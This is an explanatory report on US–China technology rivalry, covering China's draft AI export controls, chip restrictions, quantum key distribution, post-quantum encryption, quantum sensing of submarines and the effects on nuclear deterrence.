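On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Exports of 14 would be prohibited and exports of 26 restricted. Chinese companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, but they can export unlisted technologies freely once they register the contract (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). The proposed additions include methods for designing AI chips with stacked parts (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

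*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that China would restrict the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best. China would also prohibit the export of models trained on its most sensitive data. The abandoned American framework also used 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for closed models, so the two governments, each trying to keep advanced models from the other, defined them in much the same way.

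The draft has large exemptions. It excludes technology already published as open source or in academic papers, and it would still let foreign customers use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Rong gives two examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but is exempt because DeepSeek has published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than two trillion parameters and is closed, so it is not exempt.

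The terms are a little less generous for models that developers have not yet published. Xinhua reported that a company could get an automatic licence, approved more or less on filing, to release restricted technology as open source. Automatic licences would also cover joint research abroad and data centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves overseas. But the licence requirement gives officials a procedure they could tighten later. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported that Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the best models, including open ones, since June. It advised businesses that rely on Chinese models to keep a backup.

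The ministry said it wanted the draft to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. Retaliation against Washington was probably not the main reason for it. Rong stresses the case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. America's Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion or more, but Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft would give officials clearer grounds to act before another company sold its technology this way.

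In one provision, the ministry promised easier exports for certain projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. If officials apply this widely, countries will have a practical reason to join the Chinese-led group. That would make it more like a technology bloc than a list of signatories to a declaration.

### Open models as a link between the two sides

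When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Open models therefore pass between countries whose governments restrict nearly all other technology exchange. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up about 17% of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for millions of customers.

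Use of DeepSeek's chatbot follows political lines much more closely. In January 2026 Microsoft, a competitor, estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but low in North America and Europe. The leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in those four countries, so people there use what is available. Although the figures are only estimates, they are some of the best evidence in AI that shutting countries out of a technology divides users into groups.

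Armed forces can download open models too. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence, on an early version of Meta's open Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to stop the researchers. The case supports the argument for tighter controls on open models, although a government that banned its own companies from publishing model weights would leave the market to foreign companies.

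### Russia's small part

China and Russia have announced much more cooperation on AI than they have publicly demonstrated. The clearest joint project is the laboratory Huawei set up with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 2020. At the start of 2025, Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers, to work more closely with China. Balazs reports that Sberbank then announced plans for joint projects, at about the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough. Neither the laboratory nor the bank has published enough to show what the work has produced, and just as little is publicly known about the 2024 talks on military AI.

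Russia is more a user of Chinese AI than a member of a bloc with China, and it can benefit from Chinese models without a formal partnership. T-Bank, another large Russian bank, built its T-Pro model on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Russia has few advanced chips and little prospect of making them, so open models probably help it more than a joint laboratory could.

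### How far the split has gone

The separation is clearest in chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2022, Nvidia made about 26% of its sales in China, including Hong Kong. Three years later the share was 13%. Sales there had more than doubled, from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, but sales elsewhere had grown even faster. The main break came in 2025. The US government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April and allowed them again in the summer, but the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying it. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. By the time the US government opened the way for H200 sales, China was also helping to keep Nvidia's chips out.

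Chinese production was far from filling the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Despite this growth, Chris McGuire, a former American official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and only 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was expanding faster. McGuire supports the controls and was making a forecast, so his exact percentages call for some caution, but modest errors would still leave Huawei far behind.

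Leading Chinese and American models are much closer in capability than one would expect from the chip figures. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This short lag suggests that ideas still move quickly between the two countries. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones and use their computing power efficiently. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, while Chinese companies find ways around them.

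American and Chinese AI research has separated very little so far. Wired examined the papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found that 141 of 5,290 in 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. That share is small, but it stayed close to 3% through another year of tightening rules. Chinese authors often used American open models, and American authors used Chinese ones. However, companies publish less about their most advanced work, so conference papers may make the field look more open than it is.

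### A narrower science agreement

The US–China Science and Technology Agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979, gives government scientists a framework for working together. A joint study under the agreement in the 1990s showed that taking folic acid around the start of pregnancy prevents many cases of spina bifida. The two governments used to renew the agreement about every five years. In 2023 the United States agreed only to short extensions, and in August 2024 it let the agreement lapse while the two sides negotiated.

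On 13 December 2024 the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement for five years in a narrower form. It now covers only basic research between government agencies, in fields such as weather and public health, and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum technology. It also has new terms on researcher safety, equal access to data and dispute settlement.

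The practical effect on AI is probably small, because universities and companies do most AI research and never needed the agreement to write papers together. The agreement matters more as a sign of what each government will defend. Even its supporters in Washington accepted that they could keep it only by excluding the most valuable technologies.

### What separation could cost

*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) estimates what would happen if trade between a Western and an Eastern bloc became so expensive that it almost stopped. Its model assigns every country to a bloc according to its foreign policy and assumes that countries learn partly by importing parts that contain better technology. In this scenario, the typical loss of welfare (roughly what people can afford to consume) by 2040 is about 4% in the Western bloc and more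 than 10% in the Eastern bloc. Poorer regions lose most because they have the most to learn from imports.

These numbers describe an extreme case, since AI controls cover a small part of world trade and many countries would refuse to join either bloc. The model is more useful for showing how separation does damage than for estimating the total. The losses are much smaller when Góes and Bekkers remove the spread of ideas from their model, which suggests that separation does lasting damage by slowing learning as well as by reducing sales. For now, open models and joint papers keep that learning going in AI.

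### Have the American controls worked?

Supporters say the controls preserve America's lead and slow China's military use of AI. The evidence that they preserve the lead is fairly good. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, and American companies also have more money to spend, but the chip shortage plainly slows Chinese developers.

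The military argument for the controls is weaker. Many military uses, such as recognising vehicles in drone video, need far less computing than a leading chatbot, and ChatBIT's developers started from a model that was free to download. Armies may also need only a few thousand good chips, and smugglers can supply that many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. The controls could matter more if military advantage comes to depend on the largest models, which need the most chips.

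Critics reply that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner. China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, much as it planned BeiDou before it was excluded from Galileo, and it set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. But Chinese policy had struggled to find customers for Huawei's chips because Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's better ones. After 2022, the American controls brought Huawei customers because these companies could no longer count on getting Nvidia's chips.

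Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and a developer who has learned it tends to keep buying Nvidia chips. Huang also argues that if Chinese developers move to Huawei's software and publish popular open models that run best on it, users in other countries might follow. This is plausible, but Huang's company would profit from looser rules, and Huawei makes too few chips to sell many abroad. The danger would grow if Chinese production caught up, but it is hard to say when that might happen.

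Chip controls could also affect the risk of a war over Taiwan. If China depends on TSMC's factories, it has one more reason not to start a war that could destroy them, and controls that cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's most advanced chips weaken that reason. The effect is probably slight, because Chinese companies still buy less advanced chips from TSMC and the decision to attack Taiwan would depend on much larger questions. But this is one of the few direct ways chip controls could lead to a crisis between nuclear powers.

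### Countries that use both

Many governments are trying to use technology from both the United States and China. AI Singapore, a national programme, had based some of its language models for Southeast Asia on Meta's Llama. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, while Singapore remained a major hub for American cloud companies. Malaysia has hosted American chips for Chinese customers. Mixing technology from the two countries is easier in AI than it would be in a lunar base, because a business can run a Chinese model on an American chip and replace either one later.

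Other countries want to depend less on the United States and China. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes governments investing in "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own control. Bego thinks this could produce several competing groups with incompatible systems instead of two, but acknowledges that the paper is speculative. Most countries still depend on American or Taiwanese companies for their chips, which limits their independence for now.

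The November 2026 rule makes buying from both sides harder. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials see a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule excludes qualifying companies with American headquarters. A Malaysian company building a data centre near Kuala Lumpur may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor nearby does not need. Malaysia can still use Chinese models, but it can get the best chips most easily if an American company owns them.

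## Quantum technology: shared links, closed markets and the risk to submarines and codes

China has used satellites to exchange quantum encryption keys with scientists in Austria, Russia and South Africa. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would keep Chinese companies out of most public purchases of quantum equipment in the EU, which includes Austria. Quantum technology is less mature than AI, so governments are closing markets before they know which products will be available. If they can be built, quantum computers that break codes and quantum sensors that find submarines could affect nuclear deterrence.

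EPRS's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, divides quantum technology into communication, computing and sensing. Quantum communication carries information in single particles of light, called photons. Measuring a photon usually changes it, so an eavesdropper leaves traces. The main application is quantum key distribution, which gives two users the same secret random number. They use it as a key to encrypt messages sent over ordinary networks.

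Quantum computers store information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two until someone measures it. A good quantum program makes the possibilities that lead to wrong answers cancel each other out. This works only for certain problems, including the mathematical problems behind much of today's encryption. Qubits also make frequent errors, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (Ferrazzini, 2025) describes current machines as having tens to a few hundred physical qubits, too few and too noisy for large calculations.

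Quantum sensors work because all atoms of one kind are identical and respond to their surroundings in a known way. The atomic clocks on navigation satellites are an early example. A quantum gravity sensor drops a cloud of very cold atoms and uses lasers to measure how fast it falls. A quantum magnetometer measures how a magnetic field changes the behaviour of atoms. Navies are interested in both because a submarine's mass affects the gravity around it, and its hull, usually steel, disturbs the local magnetic field.

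### How two users make a secret key

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the best-known method of quantum key distribution in 1984. It uses polarisation, the direction in which light vibrates.

1. The sender chooses a random bit and one of two coding schemes. In one scheme a vertical photon means 0 and a horizontal one means 1. In the other, the two diagonals mean 0 and 1. The sender transmits the photon and repeats this many times.
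2. The receiver does not know which scheme the sender used, so the receiver picks one at random for each photon. A correct guess gives the right bit, and a wrong guess gives a random one.
3. The users tell each other over an ordinary channel which schemes they used, but not the bits. They discard every photon for which their schemes differed, which is about half of them.
4. They compare a random sample of the remaining bits and look for errors.
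5. If there are few errors, they correct them and compress the unrevealed bits into a shorter key, about which an eavesdropper knows almost nothing.

An eavesdropper who measures every photon and sends on a replacement will pick the wrong scheme half the time, and each wrong choice gives the receiver an even chance of an error. About a quarter of the sampled bits will therefore disagree. The chance that all *n* sampled bits agree is (3/4)ⁿ, or about one in three trillion for 100 bits. Real equipment also makes errors, so users of this method discard a key only when the error rate passes about 11%.

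The technique is sure to detect eavesdropping only when the equipment is ideal, although Ferrazzini writes that it does so "with certainty". In 2010 researchers took control of the detectors in two commercial systems by shining bright light into them, and read the key without causing extra errors. The users must also prove their identities over the ordinary channel. Otherwise an impostor could make one key with the sender and another with the receiver, and pass messages between them.

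Distance is a further problem because good optical fibre loses about 99% of photons over 100 kilometres. Over 1,000 kilometres, a source sending ten billion photons a second would get one through about every 300 years. Ordinary networks boost the signal with amplifiers, but an amplifier cannot copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. A satellite avoids most of the loss because light from orbit passes through only a few kilometres of dense air.

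### Links through Chinese satellites

China launched Micius, the first satellite for quantum communication experiments, in August 2016. It orbits about 500 kilometres up and can give two distant ground stations a shared key by first making a separate key with each. Suppose its key with Beijing is 0110 and its key with Vienna is 1100. The satellite compares the keys digit by digit and publicly announces 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1010. Vienna flips the digits of its key wherever the announcement has a 1 and gets Beijing's key, 0110. An outsider who hears only 1010 learns neither key.

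The satellite, however, holds both keys, so anyone who controls it or breaks into it can read everything the two stations encrypt with the shared key.

| Partner | Distance between stations | What the partners sent |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, 2017 | 7,600 km | Two small pictures and a 75-minute video call |
| Russia, 2023 | 3,800 km | Two images |
| South Africa, 2025 | 12,900 km | Images |

The Austrian link grew out of the relationship between Pan Jianwei, who led the Chinese team, and the physicist Anton Zeilinger, who had supervised his doctorate in Vienna. Their teams encrypted the pictures with a one-time pad, which uses one bit of key for every bit of message and cannot be broken if the key stays secret and is never reused. The satellite could not supply nearly enough key to encrypt a video call this way, so the teams used an ordinary encryption method for the call and changed its key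 every second. The call's security therefore depended on conventional mathematics as well as on the quantum link that supplied the keys.

Balazs dates the Russian link to December 2023, when the press reported it, but the physicists had posted their results that autumn. Their final key was about 310,000 bits long, enough to encrypt 39 kilobytes with a one-time pad, which is much less than an ordinary phone photograph.

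The South African experiment was closer to a practical service. It used Jinan-1, a newer and much smaller satellite with a quantum payload of about 23 kilograms, and a ground station of about 100 kilograms. The satellite could produce and process up to 1.07 million bits of key in one pass. Smaller equipment should make it cheaper to add satellites and partners.

Balazs concludes from the Russian and South African tests that a quantum network for BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is technically achievable. That is fair, but a regular service would need many satellites, permanent ground stations and stores of keys for the hours between passes. Each satellite is in view of a station for only a few minutes at a time, clouds block the photons, and sunlight makes them much harder to detect.

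The political problem may be harder to solve. China would own the satellites, so Russia's armed forces would have to accept that Beijing might be able to read their messages. India, which has a disputed border with China and its own national quantum programme, would have even less reason to agree. The "BRICS network" so far consists only of separate links to China.

Two users can in principle avoid trusting the satellite if it sends them pairs of entangled photons, whose measurement results are linked. Pan's team did this in 2020 between two Chinese stations 1,120 kilometres apart, but produced only 0.12 bits of key a second, so a standard 256-bit key would take about 36 minutes. The satellite also needs a line of sight to both stations at once, which is impossible for Beijing and South Africa from an altitude of 500 kilometres.

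Ferrazzini suggests that countries without quantum communication may face an intelligence disadvantage, but several Western security agencies disagree. The US National Security Agency (NSA) does not recommend quantum key distribution for national security systems, because it needs special equipment, often depends on trusted relays and is easy to disrupt. In 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies said the technique was suitable only for niche uses. They prefer new encryption algorithms, which run on existing computers.

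No rule excluded third countries from any of the links. China's interest in the technology came partly from fear of American spying, and that fear grew after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance in 2013. China therefore already had a reason to build its own secure network before Washington restricted quantum exports.

### Controls on exports and investment

Western governments have usually agreed on their export controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decides by consensus. Russia is a member and can block additions to the control list. From 2023 several governments, including those of Spain, France, Britain, Canada and Japan, avoided this veto by separately adopting very similar controls on quantum technology.

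The United States followed in September 2024. Its rule covers quantum computers with at least 34 working qubits if their error rate is low enough, and larger machines are covered even at higher error rates. It also covers some of the refrigerators, amplifiers and electronics they need. Exporters do not need individual licences for many allied countries that have adopted equivalent controls, which gives other governments an incentive to adopt them too.

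In May 2024 Washington also put 22 Chinese organisations on a trade blacklist for their part in quantum research. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or do certain work on quantum sensors and networks. The rule is stricter for quantum technology than for AI, where Americans can still make some investments if they notify the Treasury.

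Machines that use superconducting qubits must run at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and a Finnish company, Bluefors, is a leading maker of the refrigerators they need. Chinese companies have since announced their own. Exclusion seems to have prompted these substitutes, although China was already spending heavily on quantum research and would have wanted a domestic supplier at some point. The 34-qubit threshold seems low compared with the size of machine that would threaten encryption. Governments are controlling the technology early, while few customers depend on it and they give up little by restricting it.

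Export controls burden European companies more. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, reports that the industry group QuIC wants faster licensing under the EU's controls. It has also asked for South Korea to be added to the EU's general licence, so that exporters would not need separate permission for sales there. QuIC gives no data on how long licences take, so it is hard to judge how serious the delays are.

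### Europe's Quantum Act

The European Commission's announcement *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (25 November 2026) describes a plan to turn European research into products, strengthen supply chains and prepare computer systems for quantum code-breaking. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026), the proposal has no fixed budget and still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments.

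Europe has many quantum companies but little private money for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, reports that American quantum startups raised about €7 billion in 2025, while EU startups raised €1.1 billion. European governments had announced €8.6 billion in public funding, compared with €5.3 billion from the American government. The EU Quantum Act would use government purchases to give European companies more customers.

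Under the draft, public bodies could buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control or from approved partners. Stanciuc explains that a company does not count as EU-controlled if any government, company or citizen from outside the EU controls it, so European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups would not qualify. The rule would also apply to subcontractors, and the Commission could require certain critical parts to come from EU-controlled suppliers.

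Chu (2026) reports in *EU reportedly shuts China out of quantum procurement* that the draft also admits bidders from countries in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which includes the United States but not China. An unnamed EU official quoted by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) said that companies from those countries would in principle be treated like EU-controlled ones, but that buyers could restrict a particular tender on security grounds. The American subsidiary that failed the control test could therefore often still bid, while a Chinese company would need a new agreement between the EU and China.

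Security restrictions can also affect Europe's own companies. Guancha reports that Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers, merged with an American investment vehicle and listed on Nasdaq in August 2026. A month later, France excluded it from a national defence programme. European companies often raise money in the United States because they cannot raise enough at home, but American funding may make them less acceptable to European governments.

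The proposal could also make components harder to get. At a conference in Dublin five days after the announcement, Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation said that Europe does not produce several important quantum materials at all. She warned that the EU's borders were becoming "a bit too tight" for the partners and chips it still needs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Quantum leaders back EU's Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference*). The draft leaves some room for imports, as a single imported part would not by itself decide whether a bid qualified, according to GeekRadar's *Europe's Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026).

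Chinese reactions are close to Balazs's account of how exclusion leads to counter-partnerships. The Chinese chamber of commerce in the EU told Chu that the rules risked creating closed technology blocs. Guo Guoping, who directs a quantum engineering centre in Anhui, advised Chinese companies to rely on their own technology and work more with developing countries. Guo also thought they could still compete in Europe on quality and price, as Chinese carmakers have. The Act covers only certain public purchases, so a European bank or drug company could still buy a Chinese machine if other rules allowed it.

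### Several overlapping groups

These rules group countries in different ways. The United States, Japan, Britain and most of the EU are aligned against China and Russia on export controls. In public purchasing, the EU favours its own companies and admits American ones under a trade agreement that it can override in sensitive cases. China supplies satellite links to Russia and South Africa but does not share a market with them as EU members do with one another.

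India fits none of these groups well. It belongs to BRICS, but Balazs also lists it as a US quantum partner. It is only an observer to the WTO procurement agreement, so an Indian quantum company would need a separate arrangement to sell to European governments under the Act. Without one, India would be excluded from that market for the same reason as China, despite its partnership with the United States.

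"Two blocs" therefore describes export controls fairly well, but not the field as a whole. China is outside the American and European groups, but the EU is also trying to depend less on the United States. It probably won't get far while American investors provide so much of the money. EPRS notes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on quantum technologies in May 2026, but common principles do not determine who may sell the technology to whom.

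### Rival standards for new encryption

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers to solve. One such problem is finding the nearest point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Unlike quantum key distribution, this encryption needs no lasers or satellites, so a phone can get it in a software update.

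The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened an international competition for new cryptographic methods in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. One lets two computers agree on a key, and the other two are for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or program. NIST has chosen five methods in all, by Ferrazzini's count, and European researchers helped design several of them.

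Other countries are developing their own standards. South Korea picked four methods in January 2025. The following month, a Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world for a Chinese set, and Russian cryptographers are working on Russian standards. South Korea is an American ally, so separate standards are not always a sign of a rival bloc.

Mistrust is one reason for the split. In 2013, press reports based on Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had put a weakness into a random-number generator that NIST had standardized. NIST withdrew the generator, but foreign governments learned that a standard could serve the interests of the country that set it. A separate Chinese standard gives Beijing more control, but other countries will suspect it for the same reason.

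For most users, different encryption standards could coexist, as satellite navigation systems do. Phones and servers can support several encryption methods and choose a shared one when they connect. Companies would have to test and maintain each method, and mistakes in the extra software could create new weaknesses. The separation would become much sharper if governments banned foreign methods on their networks. China already requires domestic encryption in some sensitive systems.

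Europe's draft law would add pressure to switch to post-quantum encryption soon. GeekRadar reports that some public purchases of digital equipment begun more than six months after the law took effect would have to meet post-quantum requirements. A buyer who could not find a suitable product would have to document a plan for switching later.

### Breaking codes and storing messages

RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger number. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 is slower. A typical RSA number has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find the primes quickly.

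Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break widely used encryption have fallen steeply. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could break 2,048-bit RSA in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced this to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In February 2026 researchers at the company Iceberg Quantum put the number below 100,000, using an error-correction method that needs connections between distant qubits. A month later Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a common form of elliptic-curve encryption, which protects many websites and most cryptocurrencies, in minutes.

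The best estimate for RSA therefore fell about 200-fold in less than seven years, mostly through better algorithms and error correction. Such estimates rest on designs for machines that nobody has built, and they assume that very large numbers of qubits can work together with few errors. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 1,400 logical qubits, while Ferrazzini describes IBM plans that lead to a few hundred in about five years. Ferrazzini estimates that a machine able to break today's encryption will arrive around 2035, but better algorithms could bring that date forward and hardware problems could delay it.

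Some of the danger exists already, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a warhead design sent in 2026 must stay secret for 30 years. If such a computer arrives in 2035, an adversary who kept the message can read it for the last 21 of those years. Adopting new encryption protects later messages but not the copies an adversary already has.

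For deterrence, the most important secrets are those still valuable after ten years. A submarine's position in 2026 will be useless by then, but the sound of its machinery could still help an enemy identify it, because submarines serve for 30 years or more. Old messages might also reveal weak points in nuclear command and control.

Launch orders are probably less exposed. Public accounts of launch procedures describe secret codes that crews hold in advance, and Shor's method does not work against such codes or against the standard methods that use one shared secret key. Quantum computers can speed up the search for such a key, but a 256-bit key would still be far out of reach. A more serious possibility is that an attacker with a working quantum computer could forge the digital signature on a software update and put malicious code into a military network. Governments can prevent this by replacing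 their signature methods in time, which is expensive and slow but requires no scientific discovery.

Code-breaking is therefore a greater threat to a state that changes its encryption late. It could still cause trouble in a crisis, because a government that suspects a rival of reading its messages may doubt that its orders are secure even when they are.

### Finding a submarine by its magnetism or gravity

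Several nuclear powers rely mainly on missile submarines to ensure they could retaliate after a first strike. Unlike a fixed land-based silo, a submarine can hide in an area of ocean larger than many countries. Navies search for submarines mainly by sound, which travels far through water, but modern submarines are very quiet.

Magnetometers offer another way to find them. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, which has a strength of about 50,000 nanotesla. According to one published estimate, a submarine 100 metres long changes the field by about 1.6 nanotesla at a distance of 1 kilometre. The disturbance falls with the cube of the distance:

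disturbance ≈ 1.6 nanotesla ÷ (distance in kilometres)³

At 10 kilometres, the submarine's magnetic field is only 0.0016 nanotesla. Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, a magnetometer must be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect the same submarine from ten times as far away. Patrol aircraft have carried magnetometers since the Second World War, and some later models already used atoms. Aircraft magnetometers usually work at distances of a kilometre or less.

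Laboratory instruments can measure fields far weaker than 0.0016 nanotesla, but often inside shields that keep out other magnetism. At sea, waves create small magnetic fields as salt water moves through the Earth's field. Solar storms, iron in the seabed and the aircraft's own engines add to the noise. An operator can remove much of the noise from distant sources by subtracting one sensor's reading from another's. However, the difference between the two readings falls with the fourth power of the distance to the submarine, so this method also loses range.

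In April 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese engineers had tested an atomic magnetometer suspended below a drone off the coast of Weihai. After corrections, its error was a little over 0.8 nanotesla. By the formula above, a submarine would produce a disturbance that large at about 1.25 kilometres. The test measured how well the instrument could map the magnetic field, and careful processing might find a moving submarine in noisier data. Still, that distance is much closer to the detection range of existing aircraft than to the range needed to find submarines across whole oceans.

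Searching open water with short-range sensors is slow. Suppose a drone flies at 400 kilometres an hour and detects submarines up to 1 kilometre on either side. It covers 800 square kilometres an hour, so it would need 52 days of continuous flight to search a million square kilometres. The submarine would have moved long before then. Many cheap drones would shorten the search. A navy could also put sensors where submarines have to pass. A strait 100 kilometres wide would need about 50 seabed sensors with the same range, if the water was shallow enough. That is much more practical, and a greater danger to a country whose submarines must use narrow passages to reach the open sea.

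Gravity sensors face a more basic difficulty, because a submerged submarine weighs almost exactly as much as the water it displaces. The absence of that water cancels nearly all of the submarine's gravitational pull. The remaining pull comes from the uneven distribution of the submarine's weight, and it fades quickly with distance. Even without the cancellation, an 18,000-tonne submarine 1 kilometre away would pull on a sensor with only about one ten-billionth of the force of the Earth's gravity. In ship trials that French researchers published in 2018, a quantum gravity sensor was accurate to about a millionth of the Earth's gravity, which is thousands of times too coarse to detect that pull.

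Ferrazzini also lists quantum radar as a way to detect submarines but gives no evidence that it could work. Seawater absorbs radar's radio waves within a very short distance, and quantum effects do not reduce this absorption.

Quantum sensors may help submarines hide sooner than they help anyone find them. A submarine must know its position accurately to navigate and aim its missiles. If it could use quantum instruments to measure its motion and match the local gravity to a map, it would less often need to get a satellite signal near the surface, where it is easier to detect. A rival that saw a navy buying such sensors could not easily tell whether the navy meant to hide its own submarines or find someone else's.

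### Four submarines and one discovery

A small invented example shows how better detection could affect deterrence. Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and an enemy attacks them all at the same time. If the enemy finds and destroys each one with probability *p*, and success against one has no effect on the chance of success against another, then

probability of losing all four = *p* × *p* × *p* × *p* = *p*⁴

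When *p* is 0.1, the probability of losing every submarine is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. When *p* is 0.7, it is about 0.24, which leaves a 76% chance that at least one submarine survives. One submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities, so few leaders would start a nuclear war on those odds. But the country that owns the submarines might find a 24% chance of losing them all intolerable, and build more weapons or put them on higher alert. Detection can therefore harm stability well before it makes a first strike attractive.

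The calculation assumes that the four results are independent, as they might be if each submarine were found by luck. But a new sensor that worked against one submarine of a class would probably work against the others, because they share a hull design, machinery and operating patterns. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy has secretly made such a breakthrough, and that *p* is 0.9 for every submarine if it has and 0.1 if it hasn't.

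The average chance of losing any one submarine is then 0.18 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the owner put this into the formula, the answer would be 0.18⁴, or about one in 950. The correct calculation treats the two situations separately:

0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066

This is about one in 15, more than 60 times the figure obtained by assuming independence. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance of a breakthrough. Adding submarines of the same kind helps little, as even with eight the risk falls only to 0.043. A government would do better to keep some weapons that the same sensor could not find, such as missiles on trucks.

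Real fleets can be more vulnerable than in the example. Britain and France each have four missile submarines but often have only one at sea, and submarines in port are easy to find, so the relevant probability for them may be close to *p*. The United States has 14 missile submarines, as well as bombers and land-based missiles. China has six and a growing force of land-based missiles.

The advantage from a breakthrough in detecting submarines would probably not last. During the Cold War the United States used microphones on the seabed to track noisy Soviet submarines over long distances. The Soviet Union learned how vulnerable its submarines were partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold it secrets from 1967 until 1985, and it built much quieter ones. Deterrence survived, in part because the Soviet Union also had many missiles on land. Both navies spent heavily on the contest,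 and a quantum sensor could restart that kind of arms race.

There is no good evidence that closed quantum markets have brought such a sensor closer. Navies hide their methods of finding submarines even when their countries trade freely, and would be unlikely to share them in a joint civilian laboratory. But if American and Chinese physicists no longer visit each other's laboratories or publish together, each government could know less about what the other can measure and have more reason to plan for a breakthrough that may not have happened.

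## Weapons against satellites and missile defence in orbit

Nuclear forces rely on satellites, and weapons that can disable satellites already exist, unlike sensors that could find submarines across a whole ocean, which have yet to be built. The United States also plans to put interceptors in orbit to shoot down nuclear missiles. Both developments affect deterrence far more directly than any activity on the Moon.

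### What satellites do for nuclear forces

American warning satellites, most of them about 36,000 kilometres up, carry infrared sensors that can detect a missile's heat soon after launch. Ground radars cannot detect the missile until it rises above their horizon, a good part of the way through a half-hour flight. Communications satellites carry reports and orders between leaders and their forces. Other satellites photograph the ground or scan it with radar, which helps an attacker find targets such as missiles on trucks.

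The United States and Russia also use satellites to count each other's missiles. New START forbade interference with these satellites, but that protection has ended, as Stein (2026) points out in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, a paper on Russian thinking about war in low Earth orbit (LEO).

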